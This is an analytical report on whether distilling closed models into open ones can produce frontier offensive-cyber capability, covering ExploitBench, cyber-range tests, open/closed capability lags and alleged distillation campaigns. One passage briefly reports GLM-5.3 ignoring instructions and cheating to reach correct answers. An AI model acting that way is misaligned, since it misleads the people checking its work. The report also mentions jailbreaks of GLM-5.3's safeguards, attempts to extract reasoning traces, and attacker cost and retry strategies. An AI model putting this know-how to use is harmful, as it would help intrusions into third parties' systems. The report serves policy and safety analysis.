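Full traces helped on both tests. They came from defensive and ordinary programming work, while ExploitBench tests attacking skills, so skill carried over from permitted work to a hazardous task. In OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, by contrast, fine-tuning on a closed model's successful security attempts brought no improvement. The 2026 teacher was much stronger, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different students and tests.

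Reinforcement learning raised scores more than the fuller traces did. On ExploitBench, the fuller traces added 6.4 points before reinforcement learning and 9.8 after it, while reinforcement learning added 12.3 points for the student trained only on summaries and 15.7 for the student trained on the fuller traces. The difference was larger on SEC-bench Pro, where the fuller traces added 11.8 points before reinforcement learning and 7.8 after it, while reinforcement learning added at least 25 for each student. After reinforcement learning, the student trained only on summaries scored well above what the other student had scored before it.

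A developer who can't get the traces can therefore make up much of the loss with a verifier. It isn't clear whether more reinforcement learning would close the rest of the gap between the students, because light training widened it on one test and narrowed it on the other.

On ExploitBench, with a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. Raising the budget to 520,000 tokens added 8.2 points to the first student's score and 22.4 points to the second's, which put the second ahead. Presumably the full traces taught the second student to work at length, which lowers its score when the test cuts it off early.

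None of these figures shows a student overtaking its teacher. Checking that would require the teacher's scores on the same two tests with the same budgets. A rough comparison with another model suggests that the students were far behind. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench at its launch in August. Neither student came near that score, and an Astra-class model would probably do at least as well as GLM-5.3, though the test settings may have been different.

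OpenAI sells closed models and has a commercial reason to hide their reasoning, so an independent replication would help. The company used one starting model and one training procedure, and it plans to test others. Full traces are also becoming harder for outsiders to get. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those defences hold up outside the company, the student trained on summaries better indicates what an outside developer could make.

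### What a larger budget buys

The reversal on ExploitBench is one example of a general pattern in which scores on attack tasks keep rising as the tester spends more. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) set a price limit for each Cybench challenge and counted the challenge as solved only if the model's tokens cost no more than the limit. The share solved rose steadily with the limit. Most of the extra money went on reasoning and running commands.

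The same study tested defensive work, in which an agent searches a company's logs to reconstruct an attack. On these tasks, the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls, and choosing the right searches mattered more than the amount of reasoning. A student model's low running cost should therefore help it more in attacks than in investigations, at least on tests like these.

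*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) examines how an attacker with a fixed amount of computation would divide it between improving an agent beforehand and running it against the target. On a set of capture-the-flag challenges, even small computation budgets substantially improved the agent's performance. The paper recommends that safety testers keep raising the budget until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped.

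The gains depended on whether the agent could start afresh. In what the paper calls a non-stateful environment, a failed attempt has no lasting effect, so the agent can try again under the same conditions. In a stateful one, each action has lasting effects, so a wrong guess might lock an account or alert someone. Repeated attempts are then much less useful, and the attacker has to rely more on improving the agent in advance. That favours open models, because their users can train them further, while users of closed models can normally change only the prompt and the scaffold.

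### Open and closed models on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, and Claude Mythos 5 is a closed Anthropic model from June. AISI found that they performed comparably and that neither completed the hardest range.

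The comparison was unusually fair. Faisal (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that both models ran in the same scaffold with the same tools and no internet access, and that Mythos 5 had its safeguards switched off. Kimi ran as Moonshot released it and didn't refuse any of the tasks. So the closed model was close to the unrestricted version, and refusals can't explain the open model's good result.

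The samples were small, though. On one range, which simulates a small corporate network with antivirus software and other basic protections, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 tries and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The 95% interval for the difference runs from Kimi trailing by roughly 28 percentage points to Kimi leading by 48. AISI's "comparable" is a fair description, but the results are also consistent with a considerable lead for either model.

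Faisal puts the cost at about $42 per run. At a 30% success rate, each completed attack cost around $140, if failed runs cost about the same as successful ones. At that rate, five tries would give an 83% chance of at least one success, provided each try starts on a fresh copy of the network.

### Where Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill came from

Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was far below this level. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's attack skills in July 2026. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The assessment included ExploitBench, which OpenAI later used to compare its two students.

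Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. The base model stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from that later training. This is consistent with OpenAI's experiment, where reinforcement learning contributed the largest gains. Distillation may also have contributed, since developers would normally use a teacher's answers at that stage.

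Moonshot tried to limit the danger of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The model therefore kept 48 of the 57.5 points it would have gained over its predecessor, or about five-sixths.

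The simplest explanation is that most of the skill came from other training, such as programming and command-line use. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of such work, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But general programming skill can't fully explain the improvement in hacking. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, the new model scored 61.2% and the old one 55.95%, a much smaller gain than on the hacking test. Perhaps an exploit needs many steps to go right, so a modest gain in reliability at each step greatly improves the result. The remaining training material may also have included a lot of defensive security work.

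Removing the material is a weak safeguard because anyone with the weights and suitable training data can try to restore the missing skill. The 90.5% score shows roughly what this model can learn.

There is no public evidence that Moonshot used Mythos 5 as a teacher for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Kimi can't be treated as an open student that has matched its closed teacher. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, but Mythos 5 did not come out until June, so the accusation can't have been about that model.

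*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself from start to finish. The Claude models available before February were therefore presumably weaker at this than Kimi K3.1 Pro is now. If Moonshot trained on their outputs, and those outputs contributed to Kimi K3.1 Pro, then an open student has passed some of its closed teachers in a hazardous field.

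That would be a counterexample to the idea that a teacher's own test results limit what its students can do. It would be hard to interpret, though, because Moonshot also had months for further training, its own large base model, and possibly newer teachers, and nobody outside the company can separate the effects of these factors.

### GLM-5.3

On paper, GLM-5.3, made by Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has a stronger claim to a lead over closed models. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about flaws in real software, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 beat two other closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on CyberGym but did worse than Western models on other security and programming tests.

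The lead is only 0.7 points, on one benchmark, in results from the model's own maker. If the two scores are independent, the benchmark would need about 21,000 tasks for a 95% interval around that lead to exclude zero. The Mythos 5 score dates from that model's launch, so the two models may have had different scaffolds and budgets.

Outside testers agree that GLM-5.3 is strong but place it behind the best closed models. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared its ability to build exploits with that of Mythos Preview and found it close to that model's level, according to *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in presenting open rivals as dangerous, which would tend to raise its estimate, so its finding that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview without passing it is fairly good evidence that GLM-5.3 is not ahead.

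The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This supports Zhipu's report of an improvement on ExploitBench.

Complete attacks were much harder for GLM-5.3 than finding flaws. The security research firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed 3 of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading models. A model can evidently match the leading closed models on a test of finding flaws and still trail them on complete attacks. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that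 in separate tests, GLM-5.3 ignored instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating.

Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. That may matter more than a difference in skill to an attacker choosing between the two. Zhipu was not among the companies Anthropic accused of distillation in February, so GLM-5.3 offers even less evidence than Kimi about what a student can do relative to its teacher.

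### Specialist models that find flaws

The clearest reports of a small student beating larger closed models come from defensive work. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a small model trained to find vulnerabilities in code by reasoning about them. The researchers distilled the model from two teachers, filtered and corrected the teachers' reasoning, and trained the student partly on summaries of that reasoning. They report that it outperformed leading commercial models, and call this the first demonstration that small specialist models can do so on security tasks.

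The paper credits the two teachers and the corrections for much of this success. Combining two teachers and adding corrections can each give a student knowledge that no single teacher has, so the student could plausibly surpass its teachers in this one skill. But the reported lead is over commercial models, which does not show that the student beat the two models that supplied the reasoning.

Specialist training has also improved open models at exploitation, though from a lower level. MopMonk-DS-1.0-Preview is a security-trained version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open model. 机器之心's promotional article *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026) reports that it scored 24.3% on ExploitGym, a test of building exploits. That was nearly 60% above the original model's score, which implies the original scored about 15%. The specialist ranked in the top seven, but not first.

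### From a benchmark to an intrusion

A model can score well on a test of finding flaws and still be of little use on a real program. Suppose it recognises 90% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. On a test where half the functions are flawed, about 95% of its warnings are correct. In a program where one function in 1,000 is flawed, fewer than 2% are correct, and someone has to sort through about 55 false alarms for each real flaw it finds. A student could therefore outscore its teacher on the test but be less useful on the program if it raised slightly more false alarms.

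ExploitBench also tests only one part of an attack. It supplies the flaw, and the model only has to write the exploit. In an actual intrusion, the attacker must first find a way in, then move between machines and avoid detection, often without knowing what software the target runs. Cyber ranges test more of these steps together, and models score lower on them. GLM-5.3 completed fewer than a quarter of Irregular's scenarios, and Kimi K3.1 Pro failed 7 of its 10 tries on a small network with basic protections.

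These rates are low for an attacker who gets one chance at a well-defended target. They are more worrying when the attacker can try the same attack on hundreds of poorly defended targets and doesn't care which attempts succeed.

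## How close to the closed frontier can distillation bring an open model?

In late 2026 the best open models trail the best closed ones by roughly two to seven months, depending on the test and how the gap is measured. Distillation probably helps keep the gap this small, but nobody outside the companies can say how much. A student can surpass its teacher and still trail the frontier, because the teacher is usually no longer the best closed model by the time the student is released.

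### Different measures of the gap

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. He uses the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The initial lag would be about 52 days if measured to Moonshot's announcement in late October instead of the publication of the weights.

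The lag at release has varied a lot. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and, in 2026, 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months and 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The same lag in months can mean a different gap in points because the frontier doesn't advance at a constant speed. OpenAI took about eight and a half months to gain the 8 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or roughly one point a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. That is 16 points above GPT-5.5 after six and a half months, or about 2.4 points a month. A four-month lag equals about 4 points at the earlier pace and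 nearly 10 at the later one.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. It estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months and that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about $2^{4.4/5.5}\approx 1.74$ times as long. Mozilla, which promotes open AI, finds that the open models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the gap would close in about 11 months.

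Such extrapolations have a poor record. *Prediction* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend on another Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would reach zero around 3 December. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

Long trend lines can mislead, partly because benchmarks saturate. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each, a closed laboratory jumps ahead, and other developers then work out what it did and catch up. They find that in each new era open models have taken half as long to catch up as in the one before. But they measure the time to match the era's first closed model, and by then the closed laboratories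 have usually released better ones.

American government testers at CAISI have found larger gaps. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind in June. Part of the difference may come from CAISI's unpublished software test, which developers can't tune a model for. GLM-5.2 did far worse on that test than on familiar benchmarks.

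### Is the gap larger in hazardous domains?

In cybersecurity, open models trail closed ones by about as much as they do in general, or somewhat more. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short tasks that test single skills, and by almost seven on simulated networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

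In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a version of Epoch AI's index built from security tests. In October, the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best closed models scored 171, but warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

The table compares general and cyber lags for the same model or from the same organisation where possible.

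| Open model | General lag | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months (CAISI) | 4 months (CAISI); 4 to 7 months (AISI) |
| Best open models, 2026 | 4 months on average (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months in October (Barry) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months (Raschka) | About 5 months (AISI) |

GLM-5.2 is the exception, perhaps because programming was its strongest area. Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber lag is estimated from its rough tie with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, so some of the extra lag was deliberate. AISI concludes that the cyber gap has "broadly held" since July, while the models anyone can download have become more skilled.

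An open model can also be further behind on the hardest tasks than it is on average. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. But when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on building exploits for 41 known flaws, none of its exploits could run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The strongest American models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That would make sense if closed teachers pass on general programming skill but refuse to demonstrate the last steps of an attack.

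The open models cost less to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave every model the same number of attempts and tokens, so a comparison at equal cost would be more favorable to the open models.

A model half a year behind the closed frontier can still do damage. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each.

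For biology and chemistry, published comparisons give the gap between open and closed models in scores rather than months. Closed models led SecureBio's specialist tests in April, but this lead doesn't show how long an open model would need to reach the same scores.

### A moving target

Suppose a closed model with an index score of 150 comes out on 1 January, and a developer immediately starts collecting its answers to train an open student that will copy it perfectly. Collecting the answers takes a month, training takes three months, and testing and publishing take another month. Meanwhile, the closed frontier rises by 2.4 points a month.

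| Date | Student's developer | Best closed model | Student |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 January | Starts collecting answers | 150.0 | – |
| 1 February | Starts training | 152.4 | – |
| 1 May | Starts testing | 159.6 | – |
| 1 June | Publishes the weights | 162.0 | 150.0 |
| 1 September | Has nothing newer to publish | 169.2 | 150.0 |

The student is 12 points behind on the day it comes out and 19 points behind three months later. More generally, if the frontier rises by $g$ points a month, and the student appears $L$ months after its teacher and scores $e$ points higher, its distance from the frontier at release is

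$$gL-e$$

A student that used reinforcement learning to beat its teacher by 5 points would still be 7 points behind the frontier. To lead, it would have to beat its teacher by more than 12 points, well over the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3 shows how quickly a model falls behind when it isn't updated. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* lists it at 158 on Epoch AI's index, 5 points below Claude Fable 5. The best closed models scored 169 by late October, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, which left Kimi K3 16 points behind.

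A developer can shorten the delay by keeping its base model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out about 14 weeks after Kimi K3.

On Raschka's measure, no publicly available closed model had matched K3.1 Pro's score until Fable 5.1 did at the start of September, about 52 days before Moonshot's announcement. Moonshot therefore had little time to collect Fable 5.1's answers and train on them. If Moonshot used closed teachers at all, and those teachers dated from July or earlier, K3.1 Pro surpassed them on this general index. As with the model's security skills, that wouldn't show that distillation caused the lead.

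The frontier also includes models that are not public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI points out that laboratories could reserve their strongest models for themselves or selected customers, which would leave other developers with weaker teachers. OpenAI similarly restricts access to abilities within one model, Astra. It concluded that Astra met its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that not all users get the same access to those abilities. An outsider who distils the widely available version therefore learns from a restricted teacher, while OpenAI can use the unrestricted version to train its next model.

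### What a lead would take

To get ahead of the closed frontier in one field, an open developer needs a large $e$ and a small $gL$. Choosing a narrow field helps make $e$ large. If a closed laboratory divides its training budget equally among ten fields, a rival with a tenth of the money can match its spending in one of them by ignoring the other nine. Distillation also saves the most computation when the goal is narrow. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 reduced the pretraining computation needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH.

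The developer also needs a verifier that can score large numbers of attempts, and enough computation to generate them. Epoch AI expects that even with distillation, developers with less computation will still have to build practice environments and run the reinforcement learning themselves. They start far behind; in 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

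Finally, the open model can get ahead only if the teacher's maker doesn't improve its own models in that field. Its researchers can use the same verifier and specialise a model in the same way, with more computation and full access to the teacher's reasoning. They might not bother if the field has little commercial value, or they might deliberately leave hazardous material out of training.

In cybersecurity, verifiers are good, but the closed models keep improving. The best closed score on Epoch AI's security index rose from 157 in March, for GPT-5.4, to 171 by October, or about 2 points a month. In biology, experiments are too slow to serve as a verifier, and heavy restrictions make only the customer version of a teacher easier to beat.

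### How much does distillation contribute?

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether a developer could keep up with richer rivals while using a tenth of their computation. It doubted that the poorer developer would invent better methods faster than its rivals, or gain much more than they do from copying published ideas. It found distillation more promising, because the richer laboratory pays to build the teacher and the poorer developer gets the answers much more cheaply. Epoch AI tentatively estimated a several-fold saving in computation, which would not close the tenfold gap. A fourfold saving, for example, would give the poorer developer the equivalent of two-fifths of its rival's computation.

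The evidence behind this estimate is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper bound on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's small models provide less direct evidence. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks.

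Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks distillation matters less than it used to. In August 2026, he argued that its main use is to give a model initial reasoning habits during supervised fine-tuning, typically with about a million prompts. He expects it to help most when a developer enters a new field, such as the physics tested by CritPt, a benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. Answers from a frontier model could give the developer its first training set there, but it would still need a long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As developers put more work into that process, distillation accounts for less of the final performance.

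Lambert also rejects the idea that Chinese developers use the strongest closed models to grade attempts during reinforcement learning, arguing that this would cost too much and help too little. He adds that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 probably weren't distilled from Claude Fable 5, because it came out in June, one week before GLM-5.2 and about five weeks before Kimi K3.

These two views are more compatible than they look, because Epoch AI estimates how much computation distillation saves, while Lambert describes its share of the final performance. Reinforcement learning needs some early successes to build on, so a teacher's answers can be essential even if they directly account for little of the final score, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between distillation and reinforcement learning.

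The policy institute CNAS gives distillation a much larger role, as do Anthropic and OpenAI, which have a commercial interest in the question. CNAS argues that distillation gives Chinese developers "a reliable means to remain an even faster follower". Its main argument is that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't run such large distillation campaigns if they weren't worthwhile. It adds that China's industry for expert-written data and practice environments is relatively undeveloped, so Chinese developers may depend on American models for both. It also quotes a Fudan University researcher as saying that Chinese companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts".

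This is decent evidence that the developers find distillation useful, but weaker evidence that they need it to keep pace, because a company might distil only to save a few months or some money. CNAS says policymakers shouldn't wait for complete information before acting.

### The reported campaigns

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts, and it has since accused Alibaba of the same. SCSP, an American policy organisation, puts the total for all four at over 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 accounts.

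| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---:|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

OpenAI made a separate accusation in September. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July and stopped the activity on 28 July, when the number of users had reached 15,000. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence. Johnson's outlet asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply. SCSP notes that Alibaba denied a different allegation, about the supply of chips.

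The number of tokens matters more than the number of exchanges. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February, which didn't include Alibaba's, contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. A third of that would be 8 to 21 times the size of R1's supervised fine-tuning set of 6.4 billion tokens. That is about one order of magnitude larger, though CNAS says that even a third would be larger "by orders of magnitude". The exchanges were very unevenly divided among the companies. If they were all of similar length, Moonshot's share was 5 to 13 times the size of R1's set, and DeepSeek's was smaller than that set.

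The amounts the companies allegedly collected also don't match their results very well. Zhipu, which isn't among the four accused companies, made what CAISI considered probably the best open model in June. MiniMax allegedly collected almost four times as much as Moonshot, but Moonshot has the leading open model on Raschka's measure. This mismatch doesn't rule out a large effect from distillation, because Anthropic could count only what it detected, and one Chinese developer can distil another's open model.

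The history of the gap doesn't show how much distillation narrows it either. On SCSP's chart, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP says this convergence "does not establish causation", because benchmark scores can't separate a developer's own engineering from what it took from a teacher.

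### Why outsiders can't run the decisive experiment

A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the closed teacher's answers and once without them, keeping everything else the same. CNAS explains why analysts can't do this for a leading Chinese model. They would need the developer's starting model, its private training data and the distilled answers, which are scattered across the American services that supplied them. The training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI expects that figure to pass $1 billion by 2027. The result might also be out of date by the time analysts had it, because developers keep changing how they use a teacher.

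Comparing the strengths of finished models doesn't show much about how far distillation has brought them. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming than on abstract puzzles. That could be because those skills are easier to distil, or because developers with limited money concentrate on what customers will pay for.

A smaller version of the experiment is feasible. OpenAI's security experiment, which compared summaries with full traces, could have estimated how much the teacher's answers contributed by adding one student that received the same reinforcement learning but none of those answers. Outside researchers could do this with an open starting model and a modest budget, though the contribution might be quite different for a model trained on the scale of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
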